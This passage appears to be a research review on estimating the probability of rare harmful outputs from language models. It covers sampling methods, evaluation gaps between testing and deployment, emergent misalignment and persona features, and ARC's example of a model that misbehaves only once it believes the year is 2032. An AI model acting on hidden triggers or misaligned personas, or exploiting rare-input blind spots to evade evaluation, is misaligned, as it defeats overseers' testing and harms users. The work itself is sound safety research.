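Safety training tilts the other way. With a reward of −1 for harm and λ = 0.1, a 1% chance of a harmful answer falls to about 1 in 2.2 million, and the chance stays above zero for any positive λ. Every harmful answer becomes rarer by the same factor, so an internal mechanism that produced 30% of the harmful answers before training would still produce 30% of those that remain.

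The proportions do change if some harmful answers get a milder penalty. Suppose two mechanisms each produce half of the harmful answers, and the reward is −1 for one and −0.8 for the other. At λ = 0.1, the answers with the milder penalty make up 88% of the remaining harmful answers, and at λ = 0.05 they make up 98%. Here 1/λ acts as a large parameter, and the dominant pathway is the harmful behaviour that the reward penalises least.

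These results hold for the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. Yang and colleagues warn that training a model to produce a rare event can miss the optimum by concentrating probability on a few answers that are easy to find. Someone who looked only at the trained model's outputs would then see a dominant pathway that the original model might not have.

### Shares of mechanisms

Interpretability research studies the computations inside networks. To say whether a few of them produce nearly all harmful outputs, we need to sort these outputs into groups by the internal computation that produced them. Given the weights, the prompt and the answer, the network's internal activity is normally determined, so such a sorting is possible in principle. The share of mechanism i is then

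sᵢ = P(harm through mechanism i)/P(harm),

and a mechanism is dominant if its share is close to one.

As with the coin, the shares depend on how finely we describe the event. A useful description has few enough mechanisms to list, and each is specific enough to remove without removing the whole model.

Network components don't always divide outputs into separate groups. Suppose a harmful answer requires one component that retrieves dangerous information and another that triggers compliance. Removing either would prevent the answer, so each seems to account for 100% of the harm, but together they form one mechanism. In the opposite case, either component can produce the answer alone, so removing only one doesn't prevent it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to intervene on the components separately and together, not just record which ones are active.

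Removing the largest mechanism cuts the risk more in a model with a dominant pathway than in one without. If three mechanisms account for 90%, 9% and 1% of the risk, removing the first cuts the risk tenfold, and removing the second as well cuts it a hundredfold. If a thousand mechanisms contribute equally, removing one cuts the risk by only 0.1%, and a tenfold reduction requires removing 900.

Even a 90% share is modest by the standards of large deviation theory. Reducing a risk from one in a million to one in a billion requires removing mechanisms that together account for 99.9% of the original risk.

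These figures hold only if the other mechanisms stay unchanged. If removing the first mechanism caused another to produce 20% of the harmful outputs that the first had produced, 28% of the original risk would remain, and the reduction would be less than fourfold instead of tenfold. A mechanism that produces 90% of the harmful outputs might also be active in millions of harmless ones, so removing it could make the model less useful.

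### When use differs from testing

Mechanisms do not have fixed shares, because the shares depend on which prompts people send. If π(c) is the probability of prompt c, then

P(harm through mechanism i) = Σ π(c) P(harm through mechanism i, given prompt c).

Suppose that, in testing, mechanism A causes harm with probability 10⁻⁶ per query and mechanism B with probability 10⁻⁹. A then accounts for 99.9% of the risk. B needs a particular trigger, which appears in one test prompt in 100 million and leads to harm in 10% of those cases. If the trigger is 10,000 times as common in actual use, B causes harm with probability 10⁻⁵, ten times that of A, and accounts for 91% of the risk, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

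A developer who removed A after testing would measure a thousandfold reduction in risk, but the risk in actual use would fall by only 9%. Seeing B cause harm even once in testing would take about a billion queries on average.

The test prompts and the prompts in use can be almost indistinguishable. If they differ only in how often the trigger appears, the relative entropy of the prompts in use with respect to the test prompts is about 0.0008 nats per prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) state more generally, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, that the highest risk scores of two distributions can differ by any amount once the number of queries is large enough, no matter how small the relative entropy between the distributions.

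The same problem can occur when the prompts in testing and use come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt type that makes up one query in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion queries in use would contain about a hundred. They show that extrapolating from the highest test scores tends to give forecasts that are too low when the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt. For toxic prompts from real users, this method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models they tested.

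A mechanism's share therefore depends on both the model and the set of prompts. Anyone who reports that a mechanism is dominant needs to name the set of prompts, and it would be sensible to recalculate the shares with risky types of prompt made much more common.

### An untested proposal

No published study appears to have stated this proposal in full or tested it, though it would be easy to overlook one in such a new field. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the analysis of rare events in language models as still "at an early stage".

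The closest probabilistic work is by Dorman and colleagues, who treat an answer as a random path, tilt its distribution and examine the rare answers that result. They compare these answers by measurable features of the text, such as how often it repeats itself, but do not trace them to computations inside the network. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) instead looks for internal mechanisms that contribute to harmful content.

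A test would have to combine the two. Researchers would need to sample harmful outputs in the proportions in which the model produces them, or weight the sample to restore those proportions. They would then assign each output to a mechanism, using a rule fixed in advance, and check the assignment by disabling that mechanism. If 300 independent harmful outputs all came from known mechanisms, any other mechanism would plausibly account for at most 1% of harmful outputs, by the same calculation as for the heatwaves and the plate. Finally, they would remove the mechanisms and measure the risk again on fresh samples, to see whether it fell by as much as expected from the mechanisms' shares.

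## What sampling experiments on language models show

Several groups have measured how often language models produce rare outputs. Their results offer two kinds of evidence about whether a rare event has one main region, a set of similar outputs or internal states that holds nearly all of its probability. Some groups examined the rare outputs they collected. Others reproduced an event's probability using samples from a single proposal distribution, which may mean that the event has one main region. The strength of this inference depends on how the researchers checked their estimates.

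### Rare tokens from random inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied transformers, the standard type of language model, with one, two or four layers. Only the input was random, because the models always output the token with the highest score. Each input was a text of independently drawn tokens. The rare event was that the model output a particular token, with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight input distributions.

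One approach is importance sampling over inputs, which involves searching for texts that favour the target token and weighting them to correct for the search. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no text that makes the model output the token, so the estimate is zero.

Another approach, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the activation at the network's last layer, which in these models is the 512 numbers that represent the text and determine each token's score (its logit). We record the activations for n random inputs and transform them so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. We then choose a direction that favours the target token and split each activation into a part a along this direction and a remainder b. Combining every a with every b gives n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these in which the target token has the highest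 score. For example, 100,000 inputs give 10 billion combinations, enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

The method treats a and b as independent, but the transformation only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a is 3 on 0.1% of inputs, −3 on another 0.1%, and 0 on the rest. Suppose b has the same distribution, but a and b are never both nonzero. They are then uncorrelated. If the model produces the target token only when a = b = 3, the token's true probability is zero, but recombination gives one in a million because it pairs values of a and b that never occur together.

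Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that the method mostly overestimates, most strongly for the rarest tokens. They instead use splitting, which they apply to activations rather than to runs in time. They fit a distribution to the activations, draw a population from it, and score each member by the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token. In each round, they discard the lowest-scoring members, copy the others, and then move the activations by small random steps that keep their scores at or above the current level. If half of the population survives each round, 30 rounds reach probabilities of about one in a billion.

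On a random set of 256 rare tokens, splitting had a lower squared error in the logarithm of the probability than quadratic logit decomposition for all three model sizes. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily, the ranking reversed, because overestimating became an advantage. The spread of errors across tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the estimator. A little of this spread comes from sampling noise in the reference values, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times even in 4.3 billion inputs.

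Wu and Hilton ranked importance sampling above the methods that use activations, but only after recalibrating each method's estimates with the true probabilities. This recalibration removes estimates of zero and would not be possible in practice.

If we ignore constant terms, the activations that produce a rare token form a single convex region. Each token's score is then a linear function of the activation, apart from a rescaling that is the same for all tokens, so the target token has the highest score wherever a set of linear inequalities holds. If the activations had a normal distribution, this region would have a single most likely point, just as a convex set of distributions has a single closest one.

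Real activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In tuning, Parulekar and Liu found that a normal distribution typically gave about five times the loss of a heavy-tailed one. With heavy tails, a rare output can be more likely to come from one huge component than from many moderate ones, and there may be several components that could each produce it. The sampler may also reach activations that no text produces. Even if the last layer had a single region, different computations in earlier layers could lead to it.

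### Hard-to-read stories

Dorman and colleagues fixed the prompt and made the output random. They used TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes stories for small children, and asked how often its stories are very hard to read. Their measure is the automated readability index,

ARI = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

An index of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student.

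Every story continued the same opening, about a rhinoceros in a big forest, for 100 tokens. Dorman and colleagues first generated 4.2 million stories directly. To reach the tail, they tilted the distribution towards extreme values of the index in ten steps of increasing strength. They sampled each tilted distribution with transition path sampling, in which each move proposes a new ending for the current story. They could then estimate probability densities orders of magnitude lower than with direct sampling, using roughly the same number of generated tokens, about 400 million.

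Dorman and colleagues describe the hardest stories, which were not complex prose, as "often highly repetitive". In one, a name turns into the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times.

The formula explains part of this. A story of 60 four-letter words in six sentences has an index of 2.4. Replacing one of those words with a 120-letter word raises the index to 11.5. As with the insurance claims, one huge contribution has the same effect as many moderate ones.

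Repetition also lowers a story's probability less than ordinary text of the same length does. If each further "ru" has a probability of 90%, 50 of them multiply the story's probability by 0.005. Fifty ordinary tokens with a probability of 50% each would multiply it by about 10⁻¹⁵. Among most stories, a higher index goes with a slightly lower probability, but the repetitive stories have both a very high index and a high probability. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model reverts to simple patterns when it leaves the range of its training data.

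Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a dominant pathway in the outputs themselves. The tilt depends only on the index, so stories with the same index keep their relative probabilities, and the tilt does not distort the comparison. However, Dorman and colleagues plot the average number of repetitions at each index, not the share of hard stories that are repetitive.

The sampling also worked least well in this part of the distribution. A chain that reaches a story with both a high index and a high probability rejects nearly every new ending, so Dorman and colleagues capped the index at 15. They also discarded the tilts at which parallel chains had not converged. Even so, doubling the chains' length changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%.

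The pathway found here depends on how we measure difficulty. The name with 50 repeated syllables is little help in estimating how often the model writes complicated sentences. A judge that classifies answers as harmful or harmless can cause the same problem. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge also flags one harmless answer in 100,000, about 91% of the flagged answers are harmless, so the dominant pathway to a flagged answer is a mistake by the judge.

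### Harmful answers to 313 questions

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tests five safety-trained models on 313 harmful questions from a standard benchmark, asked without tricks to get around the safety training. An automatic judge gives each answer one of five scores, and the top two count as harmful.

For each question, they generated one answer by always taking the most probable token and 10,000 answers by sampling at temperature 1. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one harmful answer.

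| Model | Most probable tokens | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The researchers used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities with fewer samples. Their proposal distribution was a version of each model that refuses less often, made by shifting the network's internal activity along a single direction associated with refusing requests.

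The proposal has three settings, which control the size of the shift, how much of the original model to mix in, and the point in the answer at which the original model takes over. The researchers chose these settings using 10% of the questions, then applied one combination to all questions put to a given model. With 1,000 samples per question, most estimates agreed closely with those from 10,000 direct samples. Across their tests, including some on flattery and made-up facts, the researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling.

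One simple change worked for such varied questions, which matters for dominance. If harmful answers to most questions arose in unrelated ways, we would expect a shift along one direction to make some of them common and leave the others rare, so the estimates would be too low. Their agreement with direct sampling suggests that a large share of these harmful answers have something in common, perhaps an early failure to refuse.

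The size of that share is uncertain. An event with a probability of one in 1,000 gives about ten hits in 10,000 direct samples, so the direct estimate has a standard error of about 32%. For a single question, the comparison would not reveal that the proposal had missed a fifth of the harmful answers. Averaging over many questions should reveal a shortfall of that size if it occurred on every question, but could easily miss one confined to a few. For probabilities well below one in 10,000, direct sampling usually gives no hits, which leaves nothing to compare with.

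### From tested questions to new ones

The 313 questions are a small sample of what people might ask. The same researchers found that rewording a question, even without intending to deceive the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how risky the model is in use.

Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values grows with their number, to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test set to larger numbers of queries. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a given behaviour. In their model, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability falls as a power of the number of queries. For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 prompts produces the behaviour with probability 0.01%, and the riskiest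 of 100,000 with probability 1%. The negative logarithm has halved from 9.2 to 4.6. Under the model, another hundredfold increase in queries would halve it again, to 2.3, so the riskiest of 10 million prompts would produce the behaviour with probability 10%.

Jones and colleagues forecast risk for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, they had to rely on hand-made substitutes for each prompt's risk. The paper's sampled estimates can replace those substitutes. In the paper's tests, these estimates predicted both the average and the worst-case harm on unseen questions.

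A forecast succeeds only if the tail measured on the tested prompts continues smoothly beyond them, but several mechanisms together can produce a smooth tail. Forecasts can be too low if the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt, as Schwarzer and Niekum showed.

### Events with known probabilities

Yang and colleagues chose simple events so that they could check estimates of probabilities far too small to measure by direct sampling. In the most common type of event, a given token appears somewhere in a continuation of "Once upon a time". They studied 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters.

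The true probability that a token appears is easier to estimate than the probability of a harmful answer, because the model computes a probability for every token at every step. For each sampled text, one adds up the probabilities the model gave to the target token, stopping once the token appears. The average of these sums over many texts estimates the probability of the event. Even texts in which the target never appears contribute to the estimate. With 1,024,000 texts, the relative standard error was about 1% for events with a probability near one in a billion. Direct counting would need about 100 billion texts for a standard error of 10%.

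Yang and colleagues retrained a separate copy of the model for each event and used it as the proposal. They rewarded the copy for giving the target token a higher probability and penalised it for departing from the original model. They then estimated the event's probability without using the shortcut. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 of the truth in 95% of repetitions. For ten events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, in texts of 50 tokens, estimating the probability to within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Training each copy took another 38,400 samples.

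The token can appear at any of 50 positions, after an enormous number of different beginnings, so these events have no single obvious pathway. A retrained model can raise the probability of all these outputs together, because the same weights determine the next token after every beginning. One retrained model can therefore be a good proposal even if the outputs are not alike.

We can calculate the shares of different routes for some of the other events Yang and colleagues studied. They estimated the probability that three given tokens all appear among the next ten, both in a stated order and in any order. The first probability divided by the second is the share of the stated order, which is one of six possible orders. The table also shows how many samples they needed for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten.

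| Tokens | Probability in any order | Share of the stated order | Samples, stated order | Samples, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 6.6 in 1,000 | 39% | 96 | 256 |
| the, was, people | 5.1 in 10,000 | 20% | 256 | 384 |
| a, the, king | 2.0 in 10,000 | 15% | 256 | 384 |
| the, was, village | 8.1 in 100,000 | 7% | 512 | 640 |
| the, was, connect | 3.7 in a million | 34% | 1,152 | 4,096 |

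The stated order never dominates, and its share does not approach 100% as the events become rarer. This is unsurprising because choosing rarer words is not the same as increasing a large parameter. Another order might have a larger share, but the published numbers do not include the other orders' shares. The any-order event always needed more samples than the stated-order event, although it is more probable. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the need to cover several orders at once.

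They also tried the sampler of Dorman and colleagues on five single-token events. It did well on an event with probability 6.2 in 10,000, which it estimated at 6.0 in 10,000, and reasonably well on one with probability 11 in a million, which it estimated at 7.4 in a million. For the three events with probabilities below one in 100,000, it found no hits in 128,000 texts. The copies trained by Yang and colleagues produced each of the five tokens in at least 17% of their samples.

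The comparison is not entirely fair, because Yang and colleagues ran both methods themselves and used the same untuned set of tilts for every event. Still, they point out that such chains can pass the usual convergence test and miss the event altogether. The tail of the readability index has no independent reference, so the chains there could also have missed some kinds of hard story.

Even the reference probabilities could be too low, because a sample can miss rare texts that contribute much of the probability. For the rarest GPT-2 event with texts of 50 tokens, the reference is 4.0 in a billion, with a standard error of 0.7%. Suppose that one text in 100 million contained a passage after which the target token was certain to follow. These texts alone would add 10 in a billion, more than twice the reported total. Yet a sample of 1,024,000 texts would have a 99% chance of containing none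 of them, and the reported standard error would stay small. Nothing suggests that such passages exist for these tokens, but the standard error can't rule them out.

### Sampling from the original model only

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples from the original model instead of a separate proposal. The model generates many answers in parallel, all with equal weight at the start. At regular checkpoints, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to the event. Within each group, it copies some answers and drops others so that every group has about the same number, then adjusts the weights to keep each group's total weight unchanged.

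Suppose 90 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and ten look risky. After the adjustment there are 50 of each, and each harmless one has a weight of 1.8% and each risky one 0.2%. The model then continues all of them as usual. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers in which the event happened. It is correct on average for any grouping, and every occupied group keeps at least one member, so the method does not discard all the unpromising answers.

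The main test estimated the probability that TinyStories-33M would write a story that an automatic classifier rated as toxic. For one opening, about a million direct samples gave a reference probability of 12.4 in a million. The researchers then ran the weighted ensemble 40 times with 14,336 samples each. With the best grouping, the average estimate was 12.9 in a million with a standard deviation of 20 in a million, so a single run gives an unreliable estimate. The method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same accuracy.

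The study also reports that some average estimates were within 1% to 4% of the reference. This closeness is partly luck, because the reference is based on about 13 toxic stories and so has a standard error of about 28%.

Grouping unfinished texts by their toxicity score worked worse than direct sampling. The better versions grouped them first by the network's internal activity and switched to the toxicity score later. The internal activity thus carried useful information about a story's eventual toxicity earlier than the toxicity score did. This is some evidence that rare outputs have identifiable internal precursors, but it does not show that these precursors cause the outputs or that there are only a few of them.

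In another test, the researchers prepared all methods for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the same samples for lower thresholds. The table gives the estimated probabilities per 100,000 stories. One of the two proposal-based methods was also used for the 313 questions. The other, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, directs sampling towards promising story beginnings.

| Threshold | Direct sampling | Proposal for the 313 questions | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted ensemble |
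|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 28.5 |

At the original threshold, both proposal-based methods were close to the reference. At a threshold of 3, they recovered only about 40% of the probability. According to the study, this happens because the ideal proposal for the original event never produces the newly included stories. A real proposal can produce them, but so rarely that nearly every run would underestimate the probability.

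A developer who broadened the definition of a harmful answer could make this mistake without noticing it. Direct sampling revealed the shortfall in the experiment, but if harmful answers had a probability of one in a billion, it would produce no examples of them.

### From stable weights to dominance

If a proposal produces an event often and the weights of these samples are all about the same, it reproduces the original model's proportions among the outputs it produces. This does not prove that the event has a single dominant region, even if the proposal is simple, such as a coin with one bias or a model with one internal shift.

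A proposal's success is weaker evidence about the event when the proposal is more flexible, because a flexible proposal can cover many regions with stable weights. The retrained copies of GPT-2 came close to doing this.

The other weakness is that the proposal may miss a region, as the 70% coin missed the runs with few heads. Yang and colleagues split the variance of an importance sampling estimate into two parts. If P is the event's probability, N the number of samples, and r the share of the proposal's samples in which the event happens, then

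variance = (P²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term is large when the proposal rarely produces the event. The χ² in the second term measures how much the relative probabilities of the event's outputs differ between the proposal and the original model, and is zero when they are the same.

For example, suppose 90% of the event's probability is in region A and 10% in region B. The proposal produces the event half the time, but only one in a million of these outputs is from B. In 1,000 samples, we would see about 500 outputs from A, all with equal weights, and there is a 99.95% chance we would see none from B. The estimate would then be about 10% too low, with an apparent standard error of 3%. The true χ² is about 10,000, which makes the true standard error about 450%, but the χ² calculated from the sample would be zero.

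The error in this example is small because B holds only a tenth of the probability. If B held 90% and A 10%, the sample would look just as good, but the estimate would be a tenth of the true value.

Yang and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the proposal samples one side of an event often and the other rarely. Most batches contained no samples from the rarely sampled side, and the χ² estimated from them was far too small. They therefore train their proposals using the relative entropy of the proposal with respect to the original model instead of χ², because it depends mainly on outputs that the proposal produces often. This keeps the proposal from concentrating on too few outputs, but it can't recover a region that training never found. They also monitor how evenly the weights are spread, but state that this can't certify coverage.

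Mean squared relative error, the usual measure of accuracy, can hide the problem even when the true probability is known. In one case, the estimates for a token with a probability of about one in 10 billion were the worst of those compared and mostly too low, yet by this measure the token showed the greatest improvement over direct sampling. An underestimate contributes at most 1 to this error, whereas an estimate 100 times too high contributes 9,801. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude and count an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

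Mixing some of the original model into the proposal limits the damage, but how much depends on how the two are mixed. In the study of the 313 questions, they are mixed at every token. If the original model has a 10% share, each token keeps at least a tenth of its original probability, so the weight of a 100-token answer is at most 10¹⁰⁰, which is too large a bound to be useful in practice. If we instead chose one of the two models at random before each answer, as with the two coins, no weight could exceed 10. The standard error would then be at most about three times that of direct sampling with the same number of samples. A region that the proposal misses would still go undetected, however, because the original model would reach it no more often than before.

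A better check takes cases of the event that the original model produced and calculates the weight each would have had under the proposal. Cases from a region that the proposal neglects would have huge weights. If none of 300 cases does, such a region plausibly accounts for at most 1% of the event's probability. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, collecting 300 cases takes about 3 million samples, roughly as many as the researchers generated for each model when they sampled 313 questions 10,000 times each. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, it takes about 300 billion samples.

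## What looking inside networks shows

Sampling shows which rare outputs a model produces, but not which internal computation produced them. To find out, researchers change the computation and check whether the outputs change. The activations at each layer define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in this space sometimes corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, such as its tone. Researchers can shift the activations along a direction (steering) or remove their component along it (ablation).

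In 2024, researchers found that chat models' refusals of harmful requests depend largely on one such direction, but in 2025 other researchers found several directions that affect refusal. The proposal distribution for the 313 questions shifted the activations along only one direction, so it could have missed harmful answers that depend on a different one.

### A shared direction for misalignment

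The most detailed experiments concern a problem called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on the narrow task of answering 6,000 coding requests with insecure code. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

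Wang and colleagues also summarise two studies of smaller models. Turner and colleagues produced models with 14 billion parameters whose answers were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time. Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting a similar model's average activations over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones. Steering the original model along this direction made it misaligned, and ablating the direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

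The directions that Soligo and colleagues extracted from models trained on different data were also alike. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. We would expect this if different kinds of bad training activated the same mechanism. But Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, so the number of mechanisms again depends on how finely we describe the behaviour.

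### Persona features

Wang and colleagues searched for the mechanism more broadly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. It had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They recorded how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 whose activity had risen strongly. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

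The most effective feature is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports related features in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates.

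Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training texts, including malicious ones. Malicious characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes them more active, which also brings out their other habits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation using directions that the researchers extracted before any misaligned model existed and compared with random directions.

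A rough calculation shows why a shared cause can be more probable than many separate mistakes. Suppose the original model adopts a malicious character with probability one in a million, and this character gives bad advice half the time. Otherwise, the model gives bad advice by mistake in one answer out of 1,000. A single piece of bad advice is then almost certainly a mistake. But the probability of ten separate mistakes in a row is 10⁻³⁰, while the probability that the model adopts the character and then gives bad advice ten times in a row is about 10⁻⁹. The number of training examples acts as a large parameter because each example requires another rare mistake, whereas the model has to adopt the character only once. Real training only loosely resembles this search for the most probable explanation.

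The toxic persona doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour. Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, and steering with one of these caused factual errors. Advice that was obviously bad tended to activate sarcasm features, while subtly bad advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. No single feature produced the same mix of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

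### When the direction does not transfer

Li and colleagues tested whether the shared direction depends on the format of the training data. They took bad medical advice and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and rewrote both as computer code with the same content. They then compared the misalignment directions of 32-billion-parameter models they had trained on different data.

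| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The directions are similar when both datasets look like ordinary conversation, and mostly differ when one of them is code. When Li and colleagues took the direction from the Olmo model trained on insecure code and ablated it from the one trained on bad medical advice, the medical model became more misaligned. Ablating the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned.

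The low similarities don't prove that the mechanisms are separate. A direction calculated as a difference between averages can also pick up differences in content or style, so two dissimilar directions could still reflect the same mechanism. The failed ablation matters to a developer either way, because a direction found in one model may not repair another.

The amount of misalignment also depends on the question. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used the model's activations to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the more distant questions tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. A misalignment rate, like the shares of mechanisms, therefore describes a model together with a set of questions.

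### What remains after removal

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for specific components instead of directions. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models.

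To test whether these heads matter, they replaced the contributions of each model's top five with those from the original model. As a control, they did the same for five randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Heads replaced | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Random heads | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |
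| Top five | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |

Compared with the random replacement, replacing the top five removed about a third of the misaligned answers in the medical model and about three quarters in the other two. Each percentage for the top five comes from 144 answers to nine questions, so the effect sizes are uncertain. In a separate test on fixed answers, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the three shared heads' contributions from one model to another. On average, the transplants recovered 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own heads, which suggests that the heads function similarly in all three models.

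Some of the remaining misalignment probably comes from components that were contributing all along. Another possible source is self-repair, in which other components take over when researchers disable one. For example, if a head adds 10 points to a harmful token's score but removing the head lowers the score by only 4, later components have made up the other 6. Researchers can measure this by repeating the removal while holding the later components at their original values, which prevents them from responding. Haseeb and Tahir let the rest of the network respond normally, so their results include any such self-repair but don't show how much there was.

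Further training can also reduce misalignment, and it doesn't require choosing a component to remove. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and retrained it on good examples for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice. But after longer training, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing the training that caused it.

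Such quick recoveries may also have a simpler cause, such as differences in answer length. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), these differences explained most of why a few good examples appeared to realign a model almost at once. With the lengths matched, researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and aligned again.

### Common outputs made by training

All of these experiments concern outputs that training made common. On 168 questions outside their training subjects, Haseeb and Tahir's models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. Large deviation theory is of little use for events this frequent. Wang and colleagues also note that their search was relatively easy because they already knew the misbehaviour and could reproduce it without much sampling.

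Like a proposal distribution, a fine-tuned model may make the event common through a pathway that contributes little to the event's probability in the original model. Even if a persona causes a fine-tuned model to misbehave in 30% of its answers, something else may cause the original model's one-in-a-million failures.

Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although measured misalignment was still 0%. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. A model with a measured rate of 0% could still misbehave on rare occasions, so a model trained on 5% bad examples would be a good subject for the test outlined earlier, with the toxic persona as the mechanism to remove.

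### Calculating a probability from the weights

A different line of research tries to calculate the probability of a failure that nobody has ever seen. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, gives the example of a failure that happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find it once.

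Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately. In five million runs, each condition would occur about five times. Multiplying the three estimates gives an estimate of the failure's probability with a standard error of about 85%, which is rough but enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from one of 10⁻¹². With 100 million runs, the standard error would be 17%.

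The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose that one input in a trillion describes an unusual situation that brings about all three together. The probability of failure is then about one in a trillion, a million times higher than the estimate. Each condition becomes more common by only one part in a million, a change too small to detect in any sample of realistic size. The unusual situation would be the dominant pathway to the failure, and we would have to find it by examining the structure of the network.

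In an earlier example, from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a catastrophe occurs only if 20 features are active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs, treating them as independent gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰. If a common cause with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ activated all 20, this estimate would be 10 billion times too low. ARC acknowledged in the same paper that its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling.

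*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about ARC's research, describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, testers would have to forge documents that convince the model of the date. Someone studying the network might instead find three neurons that each check a different detail, such as the name of the president, and see that the harmful behaviour starts when all three are active. Testers could then fill in the documents' details at random and estimate how often all three neurons would be active together, without having to find a convincing document.

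### The matching sampling principle

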